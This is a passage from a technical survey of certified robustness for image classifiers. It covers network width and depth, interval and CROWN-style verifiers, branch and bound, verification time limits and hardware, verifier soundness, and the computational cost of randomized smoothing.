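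| CIFAR-10 8/255 | SABR | 2× | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 2× | 25.33 → 25.40 | 19.46 → 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | SABR | 2× | 28.63 → 28.97 | 21.21 → 21.36 |

Mao and colleagues write that width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but their figures contain one exception, IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Most of the gains are also small. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw over three seeds. Only two of the eleven changes, IBP-R at 2/255 and SABR at 8/255, are that large. The results are more convincing together, because if width made no difference and the comparisons were independent, ten or more increases out of eleven would occur less than 1% of the time.

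According to the paper, gains of this size match several years of progress in training methods. Better tuning has since produced gains as large without widening the network. At 2/255, SABR reached 63.28% on the double-width network, but CTBench and Kaulen et al. both achieved higher results with SABR on the standard CNN7.

Width matters much more when the network is narrow to begin with. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at 0.1, using IBP:

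| Neurons per hidden layer | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70 | 67.71 | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42 | 73.77 | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31 | 79.89 | 0.803 |

Certified accuracy rises by 12 points, compared with 0.13 for IBP on a widened CNN7 at the same radius. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so all three networks pass their input through layers narrower than the image, which is the case the bottleneck theorem describes. Most of CNN7's layers are far wider than its input. On CIFAR-10, for example, its first layer produces 65,536 values from the image's 3,072.

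CNN7 has a narrow hidden layer, a linear layer with 512 units near the end. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the wide version doubles the number of convolutional filters but leaves this layer at 512 units. The bottleneck theorem therefore can't explain why the wide CNN7 does better. Extra capacity in the convolutional layers is a simpler explanation.

The advice also applies only to training with IBP. Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 study of empirical robustness in which wider networks had higher natural accuracy but were less stable under perturbation.

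### Five architectures under one search

Kaulen and colleagues tested the advice on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a standard CNN7, a narrow CNN7 with half as many filters, a wide CNN7 with twice as many, the five-layer CNN5 and the nine-layer CNN9. They tuned hyperparameters separately for each combination of network and training method, then merged each method's results across the networks into one Pareto front of natural and certified accuracy.

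The wide CNN7 offered very strong trade-offs for all four methods, but it didn't displace the other networks:

- **SABR:** more than half of the front consists of standard CNN7 networks, mostly at the end with high certified accuracy.
- **MTL-IBP:** the front includes three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5.
- **CROWN-IBP:** the front includes one CNN5.
- **IBP:** the front includes one standard CNN7, whose trade-off is close to those of the wide networks.

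No CNN9 or narrow CNN7 is mentioned on any front. This agrees with the earlier finding that accuracy peaks at about seven layers, though a five-layer network appears on two of the fronts, which shows that the peak is fairly flat. The SABR result fits less well with the advice to widen the network, because the standard network does best at high certified accuracy, where the earlier study found a benefit from width.

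A possible reason is the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN 300 seconds per image in this test instead of 1,000, and they warn that the shorter limit may favour smaller networks. Branch and bound has to compute new bounds for every subproblem, which takes longer on a larger network. Larger networks also need more memory, so on their graphics cards the verifier could handle only 512 subproblems at once for CNN9 and the wide CNN7, compared with 1,024 for CNN5 and the standard and narrow CNN7. The verifier therefore gets through fewer subproblems on a larger network before time runs out.

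For each architecture, the table's tuning columns give the hours for the whole hyperparameter search, and the other columns give the average verification time per image in seconds.

| Network | Tuning, MTL-IBP (h) | Tuning, IBP (h) | MTL-IBP (s) | SABR (s) | CROWN-IBP (s) | IBP (s) | Time limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 114 | 63 | 9.32 | 10.64 | 6.47 | 2.16 | 300 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 182 | 75 | 16.61 | 13.95 | 5.29 | 2.48 | 300 |
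| Standard CNN7 | 237 | 96 | 47.35 | 52.03 | 27.11 | 7.39 | 1,000 |
| CNN9 | 340 | 141 | 13.60 | 18.91 | 8.15 | 3.99 | 300 |
| Wide CNN7 | 409 | 164 | 13.98 | 21.36 | 8.76 | 4.66 | 300 |

The standard CNN7 looks by far the slowest to verify only because its time limit was more than three times as long as the others'. With a limit of 100 seconds, its total verification time for MTL-IBP fell from 1,311 hours (about 47 seconds per image) to 208 hours (about 7.5 seconds per image). At 300 seconds, its average would lie between those two figures. If the combined fronts use the standard network's results at 1,000 seconds, the longer limit also gave it an unfair advantage over the other four.

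Among the other four, the IBP-trained networks take longer to verify as they get larger, from 2.16 seconds for CNN5 to 4.66 for the wide CNN7. For MTL-IBP, the narrow CNN7 takes longer than the wide one, so size is not the only influence. The averages also depend on which networks each search selected, because a network with more heavily restricted weights is quicker to verify. The time limit understates how long larger networks take, since an image that would have needed an hour counts as 300 seconds.

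The search may also have put CNN9 at a disadvantage. It ranked settings by the share of images that fast, incomplete checks could certify, and one of those checks, IBP, gives looser bounds as networks get deeper. Settings that would have worked well for CNN9 under complete verification may never have reached that stage.

### Depth in Lipschitz networks and smoothing

Lipschitz networks also accumulate error with depth, but different weights cause it than in IBP. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a simple bound on its sensitivity. The layer that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b) stretches every vector by exactly √2. Six such layers stretch it by 8, and the product of their constants is also 8, so this bound is exact, while IBP's is eight times too large.

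The product of Lipschitz constants loses precision when layers stretch different directions, and it can then be looser than IBP. If one layer doubles only a and the next doubles only b, each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, although together the layers only double the input. IBP loses precision when paths cancel, but it is exact here because the two coordinates never mix.

Orthogonal layers remove this second source of error, because the product of their Lipschitz constants stays at 1 at any depth. Depth can still reduce the certified radius by shrinking the margin. If a ReLU layer switches off half its units at random, a small difference between two inputs loses about half its squared length. After six such layers, about an eighth of the original length remains, while the network's Lipschitz bound is still 1. Training can counteract this by keeping the important units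 on. An activation that sorts its values in pairs avoids the problem, because it changes only their order.

Lipschitz networks need no separate verifier, so extra layers don't lengthen a search for proofs. How much a deeper network can gain depends on whether training can still produce large margins under the Lipschitz constraint.

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so its certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), does not depend directly on the number of layers. A larger network changes the result only if it classifies noisy images better or worse, which changes the vote share p. Certification time grows in proportion to the time for one pass through the network. If a larger network takes 1 millisecond per noisy copy instead of 0.1, then 100,000 copies take 100 seconds instead of 10.

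### One network for all, or the best for each?

CTBench uses one network for every method. This is the right design for a claim about training losses, because any difference in the scores then comes from the method and its tuning, not from the size of the network. It also takes less compute than trying several networks for each method.

Using the same network for every method favours some methods over others, because depth harms a method in proportion to how much it relies on IBP bounds through the whole network. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues explain that TAPS runs IBP through only the first part of the network because IBP's error grows exponentially with depth. A depth that suits plain IBP may therefore be too small for TAPS. The seven-layer optimum was found with IBP training, and nobody has shown that it holds for the other methods.

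Width can also change a ranking. In the earlier table, IBP leads SABR by 0.05 points on the standard CNN7 at 8/255, but SABR leads by 0.97 points on the double-width network. Seed noise could account for much of this change, but readers would not see that the order is uncertain if a paper tested only one width. At 2/255, SABR's lead over IBP-R shrinks from 1.97 to 1.25 points when the width doubles.

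The alternative is to let each method use its best network within the same computing budget. This suits a user who wants the best certified classifier, whatever its architecture. It is also the only workable way to compare different families of methods, since Lipschitz methods need their own networks.

An equal budget is hard to define. Kaulen and colleagues used the same search procedure for each architecture. With MTL-IBP, the search took 3.6 times as many hours for the wide CNN7 as for CNN5, so CNN5 could have had 3.6 times as many trials given equal hours. Tuning therefore favoured the larger network, while the 300-second verification limit favoured the smaller one. These biases may not cancel out, so the combined fronts don't show which architecture is best for a given amount of compute.

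An equal budget would also help methods that train quickly. Tuning IBP on the wide CNN7 took 164 hours, while tuning MTL-IBP on the standard network took 237, so IBP could use the wider network and still take less time to tune. At 2/255 this would hardly matter, because IBP's 56.18% on the double-width network is still eight points behind CTBench's MTL-IBP result on the standard one. At 8/255 the two methods are level on CNN7, so using an equal budget could decide which comes first.

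To support a claim that one training loss is better than another, a good compromise is to test every method on the standard network and one wider network. A lead of eight points will hold on the wider network, but a lead of half a point may not. Going by the figures for IBP and MTL-IBP, tuning on the wider network would take about 1.7 times as much compute as tuning on the standard one.

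## How is computing time traded for tighter certificates?

A verifier with more time can certify more images, up to the limit set by the network's true robustness. How much it gains depends on how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds alone recover almost all the certified accuracy of an IBP-trained network but certify almost no images for an MTL-IBP network. The common deterministic verifiers are IBP, CROWN, CROWN with optimised slopes, and branch and bound, each building on the one before.

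### From intervals to optimised lines

For the toy classifier's margin, m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, IBP gives a lower bound of −0.1 at ε = 0.4, although the true minimum is 0.1.

CROWN keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. On the toy classifier it works as follows:

1. Find the range of the ReLU's input, here [−0.4, 0.4].
2. Enclose the ReLU between two lines over that range: ax ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.2. Any slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line.
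3. Start from the margin and replace the ReLU with one of the lines. The ReLU has a plus sign here, so a lower bound needs the lower line: m(x) ≥ 0.1 + (a − 0.5)x.
4. Take the smallest value over the ball, which is 0.1 − 0.4·|a − 0.5|.

CROWN sets the slope a to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. Both values give a lower bound of −0.1 here, no better than IBP's. Setting a to 0.5 gives 0.1, the exact minimum.

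In a deep network, step 1 takes most of the computation, because CROWN needs a range for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. Plain CROWN finds these ranges by repeating steps 3 and 4 for each hidden layer, so the total number of layers it passes through grows roughly with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP saves time by taking the hidden ranges from IBP and working backwards only once, from the output. Mao and colleagues estimate that a training step with CROWN-IBP takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary one, compared with twice as much for IBP.

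α-CROWN adjusts each of CROWN's slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Starting from a = 0, the toy bound rises steadily until a reaches 0.5. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the search can stop once the bound is positive, which happens here when a passes 0.25. Each adjustment repeats CROWN's calculation, so a hundred adjustments take at least a hundred times as long as CROWN alone.

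For some networks no slope is good enough. The margin

0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

is 0.1 for every x, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so a lower bound on the margin needs that ReLU's upper line, 0.2 − 0.5x. The bound becomes −0.1 + (a − 0.5)x, and even the best slope leaves it at −0.1. The error comes from enclosing the two ReLUs separately, which allows both to be positive at once.

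### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes this error by treating the on and off states of a ReLU as separate cases. De Palma and colleagues describe the usual design, which combines an incomplete verifier with an attack:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, the input is not robust.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this case needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the case in two, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
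4. Repeat for each new case until none is left, an attack succeeds or time runs out.

On the original toy classifier, splitting on the sign of x gives a margin of 0.1 + 0.5x for positive x and 0.1 − 0.5x for negative x. The minimum is 0.1 in both cases, so one split certifies the input. The same split certifies the two-ReLU example, where the margin is exactly 0.1 in each case.

The bound for each case has to use the condition that defines that case. Over the whole ball, 0.1 + 0.5x falls to −0.1 at x = −0.4, but the ReLU is off there and the formula doesn't apply. β-CROWN adds the condition to the linear bound. When the ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can't raise the expression, and 0.1 + (0.5 − β)x is still a valid lower bound. Setting β = 0.5 makes this bound 0.1 for every x. With one input, shrinking the range of x would be simpler, but in a real network the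 condition usually concerns a hidden unit and doesn't correspond to a smaller box of inputs.

The number of cases can double with each split. On CIFAR-10, CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs. In CTBench's MTL-IBP network at 2/255, sampling showed that 1.53% of them, or about 3,500, were unstable around a typical image. Checking every combination of their states would mean 2³⁵⁰⁰ cases, so branch and bound is practical only when the bounds become positive after few splits.

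Better bounds therefore reduce the number of splits needed. The α,β-CROWN verifier combines optimised slopes with the β terms and, as Ladner and colleagues describe, adds cutting planes. These are linear inequalities that hold for the real network but rule out some combinations of neuron values that are allowed when each neuron is enclosed separately. In the two-ReLU example, the inequality ReLU(−x) ≤ ReLU(x) − x would prove the margin without any split. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices.

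Results from the 2026 verification competition show roughly how much these additions help. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, solved about half as many main-track instances as α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics card, so some of the gap may be due to hardware.

### How the verifier can reverse a ranking

Mao and colleagues certified the same six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

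| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound (MN-BaB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

Branch and bound ranks the methods in the reverse order of IBP. CROWN-IBP certifies far more images than IBP does for the newer methods, but it still ranks MTL-IBP last.

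Most of the ranking under branch and bound reflects real differences in robustness. Attacks show that the IBP network's true robust accuracy is at most 56.10%, well below the 64.41% that MN-BaB proved for MTL-IBP. The same comparison places CROWN-IBP above IBP, TAPS above CROWN-IBP, and SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP above TAPS. Only the order of the top three is uncertain, because their ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap: 63.61% to 65.56% for SABR, 64.21% to 66.09% for STAPS and 64.41% to 67.69% for MTL-IBP.

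A second set of networks shows a similar reversal. Kaulen and colleagues retrained four methods with their published settings and checked the networks with CROWN. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 53.21% for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. In the original papers, complete verification gave 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR, while the published figure for IBP was 52.85%. This comparison is less controlled than CTBench's because the networks differ, and the published IBP figure may not come from complete verification. Still, a stronger verifier couldn't have raised the retrained IBP network to the published MTL-IBP and SABR figures, because attacks limit it to 57.50%.

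At 8/255, the retrained networks differ much less. CROWN certifies 34.47% for SABR, 33.63% for IBP and 32.33% for MTL-IBP, although MTL-IBP has the highest published score of the three, 35.44%. Part of MTL-IBP's drop comes from the retraining, because the original network had a reported score of 34.64% under an incomplete check.

These results compare networks tuned by their designers for complete verification, so they don't show that IBP is the better training method for someone who has time to run only a fast verifier. Kaulen and colleagues' hyperparameter search is better evidence on that question because it ranked settings using only IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. One measure of each method's results is the hypervolume of its Pareto front. With accuracies written as fractions, this is the area containing all pairs of natural and certified accuracy that some network on the front equals or beats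 on both.

At 2/255, the hypervolume was 0.482 for MTL-IBP, 0.475 for SABR, 0.457 for CROWN-IBP and 0.399 for IBP. The newer methods therefore lead even under fast verification if they are tuned for it. The hypervolume is an area, so it can't exceed the highest natural accuracy on the front times the highest certified accuracy. If no MTL-IBP network on the front had a natural accuracy above 84%, at least one must have had a certified accuracy of about 57% under fast verification, more than the 55.99% that CTBench's IBP network reached with branch and bound. At 8/255, IBP had the largest hypervolume, 0.213 against 0.203 for MTL-IBP.

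A cheap verifier can thus reverse the ranking of a fixed set of networks without reversing the ranking of the training methods.

### What a longer time limit buys

Complete verifiers in this field usually have a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues tested how their CIFAR-10 results would change with a limit of 100 seconds and found nearly the same Pareto fronts. At 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these totals fell by factors of 6.3 and 7.0.

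On TinyImageNet, preserving the fronts required a limit of 250 seconds, and the savings were smaller. The total time fell from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP (a factor of about 1.7) and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR (a factor of about 2).

On CIFAR-10, computing time is spread unevenly across images. About 84% of MTL-IBP's total went to searches that had already lasted more than 100 seconds.

The average time per image also limits how many images can have timed out under the shorter limit. For MTL-IBP, the average was 7.5 seconds under that limit. Every image that times out uses all 100 seconds, so at most 7.5% of images can have timed out. Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds could add at most 7.5 points to the networks' average certified accuracy, and the gain is smaller if some of these images time out again or turn out to be vulnerable. The longer limit added about 40 seconds per image on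 average. Since no image can add more than 900 seconds, at least 4.4% of images must have been unsolved after 100 seconds.

A gain of several points would be large compared with the differences between the best methods. The short time limit works for choosing settings within one method because its networks tend to lose similar numbers of certified images, so the shape of the front stays much the same. It is riskier for comparing methods, since some have many more undecided images than others.

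Running the verifier beyond 1,000 seconds would also help some methods more than others. In CTBench at 2/255, the gap between certified and adversarial accuracy is 3.28 points for MTL-IBP and 0.11 for IBP. These gaps are the most that any sound verifier could add to certified accuracy on these networks.

### When is a cheap check a good substitute?

Kaulen and colleagues ran complete verification only on networks that did well under the fast checks. They then compared the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives these correlations and the average verification time per image in seconds for CNN7, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

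| Method | Time, CIFAR-10 2/255 | Time, CIFAR-10 8/255 | Time, TinyImageNet 1/255 | Correlation, 2/255 | Correlation, 8/255 | Correlation, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 | 16.3 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 | 45.7 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 | 37.4 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fast checks rank the methods in almost the same order as complete verification at 8/255, but they are much less reliable at 2/255, especially for MTL-IBP. This fits the verification times, which fall by a factor of three to four for the newer methods from 2/255 to 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues explain that complete verification helps most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while in the other settings incomplete verification is often enough for most provably robust images. The lower natural accuracy at 8/255 presumably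 also saves time, because a misclassified image needs no proof.

The times don't always follow this pattern. IBP networks took almost twice as long at 8/255 as at 2/255. On MNIST at 0.3, MTL-IBP networks averaged 55 seconds, more than in any setting in the table, although their time limit was only 300 seconds.

The correlations come from small samples. The perfect correlation for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet comes from two networks, which can only give 1 or −1 unless they tie. The 0.33 at 2/255 comes from ten networks, too few to distinguish it from zero. The networks also all come from the Pareto front, where certified accuracies can be so close that small changes alter the order. The faster checks would probably agree better with complete verification over the full range of settings, including bad ones.

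Kaulen and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single method, so the average of 0.76 does not apply to comparisons between methods. CTBench's table shows how misleading a quick check can be across methods. Kaulen and colleagues avoid this problem by searching each method separately and using complete verification for the final comparison. Their search could still miss a good MTL-IBP network at 2/255 if that network scored poorly on the quick checks.

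### Should certified training aim for cheap verification?

Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to train networks that can be verified with little computation, instead of raising scores by extending time limits. They argue that computationally demanding verification could restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters, and that much shorter limits are enough to tell methods apart.

A system that needs a certificate for each new image has to run the verifier each time. A verifier that takes an average of 47 seconds on a data-centre graphics card would be too slow for most uses that need a quick answer, while IBP takes only a fraction of a second.

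The main argument for long time limits is that short ones make it harder to tell a vulnerable network from one whose robustness is hard to prove. With IBP as the verifier, CTBench's MTL-IBP network scores very poorly, although it is more robust than the IBP network. Rewarding only quick proofs would also encourage training methods that restrict weights heavily, which reduces natural accuracy.

Results under long time limits also partly show what better verifiers could certify in less time. Better verifiers can raise a network's certified accuracy without changing its weights, and a proof that takes 1,000 seconds today may take 100 in a few years. CTBench publishes its trained networks, so others can certify them again. But a future verifier can't restore natural accuracy that a network lost because its designers tuned it for quick proofs.

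Kaulen and colleagues consider long time limits necessary for the strongest certified accuracies in published results, but not for finding good settings, which is less strict than their general call suggests. Researchers could serve both purposes by recording when each proof finishes. One run per method with a limit of 1,000 seconds would then give the certified accuracy at every shorter limit on the same hardware, so readers could see which method leads after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds.

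### The same limit on different hardware

A time limit in seconds doesn't fix the amount of computation. Mao and colleagues gave MN-BaB 1,000 seconds per image at 2/255 on an Nvidia L4 graphics card, while Kaulen and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN the same time on an H100, which is much faster. A higher certified accuracy in the later study could therefore come from the training, the verifier or the graphics card.

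Memory also affects how much a verifier can check, because modern verifiers process many branch-and-bound cases in parallel. On the H100, α,β-CROWN handled 1,024 cases at once for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on TinyImageNet, whose images are larger. A card with less memory would process fewer cases before the time limit, even if it calculated equally fast.

Kaulen and colleagues say that tuning the verifier α,β-CROWN is crucial for strong results, but they kept its standard configuration to avoid favouring one training method or architecture. The standard settings may still suit some networks better than others.

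The verification competition lets each team choose among machines of equal cost, but these still differ in speed. Ladner and colleagues list two machines with a graphics card and a third with 64 processor cores and no graphics card. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used the newer of the two graphics machines. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjust the time limits to account for it.

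Papers on certified training could at least report the graphics card, the verifier version and its settings. Limiting the number of cases examined, instead of the running time, would remove some of the dependence on hardware, but it isn't fair either, because a verifier that spends more time on each bound may need far fewer cases.

### How quickly are verifiers improving?

Recent work aims to reduce both the number of cases and the time spent on each. α,β-CROWN now derives cutting planes from the cases it has examined, and it can split on other activation functions as well as ReLU. Kaulen and colleagues also cite 2025 work on clipping the region each case covers and on stopping searches early when they are unlikely to succeed.

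The verifier Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, took its developers two months to build with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines mostly known techniques, including optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics card.

The competition's benchmarks change from year to year and favour difficult instances, so its results don't show how much these advances add to certified accuracy. CTBench is more informative, because the gap it reports between a network's adversarial and certified accuracy is the most that any new verifier could add on that network. At 2/255, the gap is about 2 to 3 points for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it is below 1 point for all six certified-training methods, so much higher certified accuracy there will require better-trained networks.

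The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is much wider for networks without certified training, such as CTBench's PGD network. A future verifier that could handle such networks might change the ranking more than any recent training method has. The gap was also wide on large photographs in 2023, when De Palma and colleagues cited an adversarial accuracy of 57.70% on ImageNet at radius 4/255. The best certified accuracy they cited was 9.54%, on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet and at the much smaller radius of 1/255.

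### Can a verifier certify a vulnerable input?

All these comparisons assume that verifiers are sound. The mathematics behind IBP, CROWN and branch and bound guarantees this for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. If rounding turns a slightly negative bound into a positive one, the verifier certifies an input without a valid proof.

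One remedy for rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT offers floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

Rounding also affects the network itself. Two programs can use the same weights but do the arithmetic in a different order and get slightly different scores, so an input very close to the decision boundary may be a counterexample in one program but not the other. The effect on certified accuracy is probably small, because it matters only when the worst-case margin is almost zero.

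The competition changed its rules in 2026 to deal with such borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and both answers would be correct. The new rules require the altered input to lie exactly within the region. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

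Programming errors can be more serious than rounding errors, and a false proof is hard to detect. When tools disagree in the competition, the tool reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns the same points as a correct one.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors with 26 networks that have known counterexamples. The networks were trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, robust answers at most other inputs. The collection contains 206 hidden counterexamples and covers several architectures, activation functions and perturbation radii.

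The counterexamples have to be hard for attacks to find, because most verifiers begin with an attack and stop if it succeeds, before reaching the part that the benchmark is meant to test. Every instance in the version used in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues note in their report on the competition that a claimed proof on any of these instances probably indicates a bug. Passing the test doesn't establish that a verifier is sound, since a bug may appear only with other types of layer or larger networks.

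Some competition tools don't aim for strict proofs. SobolBox, which came twelfth in 2026, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation. It can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its author describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, so they shouldn't count towards certified accuracy.

Researchers who train certified networks can check their verifier by looking for images that it certified but an attack broke. They already run such attacks to measure adversarial accuracy. They can also sample inputs from the perturbation ball and test whether the network's outputs stay within the verifier's bounds, as the verifier ACT does automatically. Agreement between two verifiers helps too, but MN-BaB and OVAL, which Mao and colleagues compared, rest on the same principles and could share a mistake.

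## What does a randomized-smoothing certificate cost, and can it be compared with a deterministic one?

Most of the computing time in randomized smoothing goes to running one network on thousands of noisy copies of the same image. These runs are needed to certify an image, and a smaller number is needed to classify one.

### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

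1. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and choose the class with the most votes.
2. Run it on many new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the class's true vote share. The probability that p is above the true share is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

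Step 2 needs new copies because the winning class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and counting those votes again would overstate its share. A wrong choice in step 1 does not invalidate the certificate. The wrong class will rarely get more than half of the 100,000 votes, so the procedure will almost always abstain.

The table gives the certified radius for different vote counts, with α = 0.001. The last column shows what the radius would be if the true vote share were known exactly.

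| Votes for the chosen class | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11σ | 1.23σ | 1.26σ | 1.28σ |
| 99% | 1.98σ | 2.21σ | 2.29σ | 2.33σ |
| 100% | 2.46σ | 3.20σ | 3.81σ | unlimited |

The bottom row is the largest radius that each sample size can certify. If the true share is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ. This probability equals α when p = α^(1/n), so even a unanimous vote can't support a lower bound on p above α^(1/n). This radius grows very slowly with n. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 5σ would take 24 million.

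Lowering the error probability α requires much less extra computation than certifying a larger radius. At α = 0.001, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates would be false on average, which is 0.1 points of certified accuracy. If α were one in ten million, all 10,000 certificates would hold simultaneously with 99.9% probability, and the cap on the radius would fall only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

These guarantees also assume that the noise is exactly Gaussian, which a computer can only approximate. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) replaces the Gaussian samples with random integers, for which it can bound the effect of numerical errors. Its certified accuracies are essentially the same as the usual procedure's.

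### Time per image and the size of the test set

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a single graphics card. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours for one noise level and a week for four. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days, so they certified 500 of them.

Small test sets make the results less precise. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, 1.6 with 1,000, 2.2 with 500 and 3.5 with 200. Two methods tested on different sets of 500 images would have to differ by more than six points for the gap to be statistically significant. Using the same images for both reduces this uncertainty, because the methods tend to succeed and fail on the same images.

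### Stopping early

Many images don't need 100,000 copies. For example, certifying a radius of 0.435 with σ = 0.25 requires a vote share of at least 95.9%. An image with a true share of 99.9% will normally pass after 1,000 copies, and one with a share of 50% has clearly failed by then. An image with a share of 96.1% needs roughly 100,000 copies because it is so close to the threshold.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses this fact when the target radius is fixed in advance. Its procedure draws a small batch of samples, then either certifies the image, stops without certifying it, or moves on to a much larger batch. Because it can stop at several points, the allowed error probability has to cover all of them together. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes confidence sequences,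 bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so sampling can stop at any time.

Saving time is harder when the goal is the largest possible radius for each image, since more copies always help a little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, chose the sample size separately for each image while limiting the loss of radius. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this made certification more than three times faster and reduced the radius by 0.05. It works because using fewer copies reduces the radius much less for some images than for others. In the table above, going from 100,000 copies to 10,000 reduces the radius by only 0.03σ when the top class gets 90% of the votes, compared with 0.61σ when the vote is unanimous.

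A loss of 0.05 would still matter in a comparison, because some leading methods differ by less than that in average certified radius. Adaptive sampling with a fixed target is safer for a benchmark because it uses fewer copies mainly on images whose result is already clear.

### What denoisers add to the cost

Most early smoothing methods trained a network to classify noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead removed the noise with a diffusion model, which is trained to recover images from noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Both networks can be existing ones, and the same diffusion model works at every noise level.

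This approach improved certified accuracy at small radii. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, it reached 71.1%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues and 57% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, the best version reached 65.5%, using a classifier pretrained on a larger image collection. Accuracy was 63.8% when the denoiser and classifier were trained only on CIFAR-10 and the classifier was then fine-tuned on denoised images.

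The method saves training time but makes certification slower. The two networks together process 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes. Certifying the whole test set would take two weeks for each noise level. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each image and tested 1,000 images. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. If that is the time for a whole batch, one certificate takes about eight minutes. If it is the time for each noisy copy, one certificate takes over four hours.

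Using fewer copies also lowers the scores at large radii. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 copies, an image reaches a radius of 3 only if at most three votes go to other classes. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 100 votes. The method certified 13.1% of ImageNet images at this radius, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier result. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the denoiser adds misleading details when the noise is strong, but the smaller sample may explain part of it.

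The denoiser ran only once per noisy copy. Running it step by step, as image generators do, takes hundreds of passes, and the classifier recognised the resulting images less well. A newer sampler with 35 passes raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. Certifying an image with this sampler could take more than an hour.

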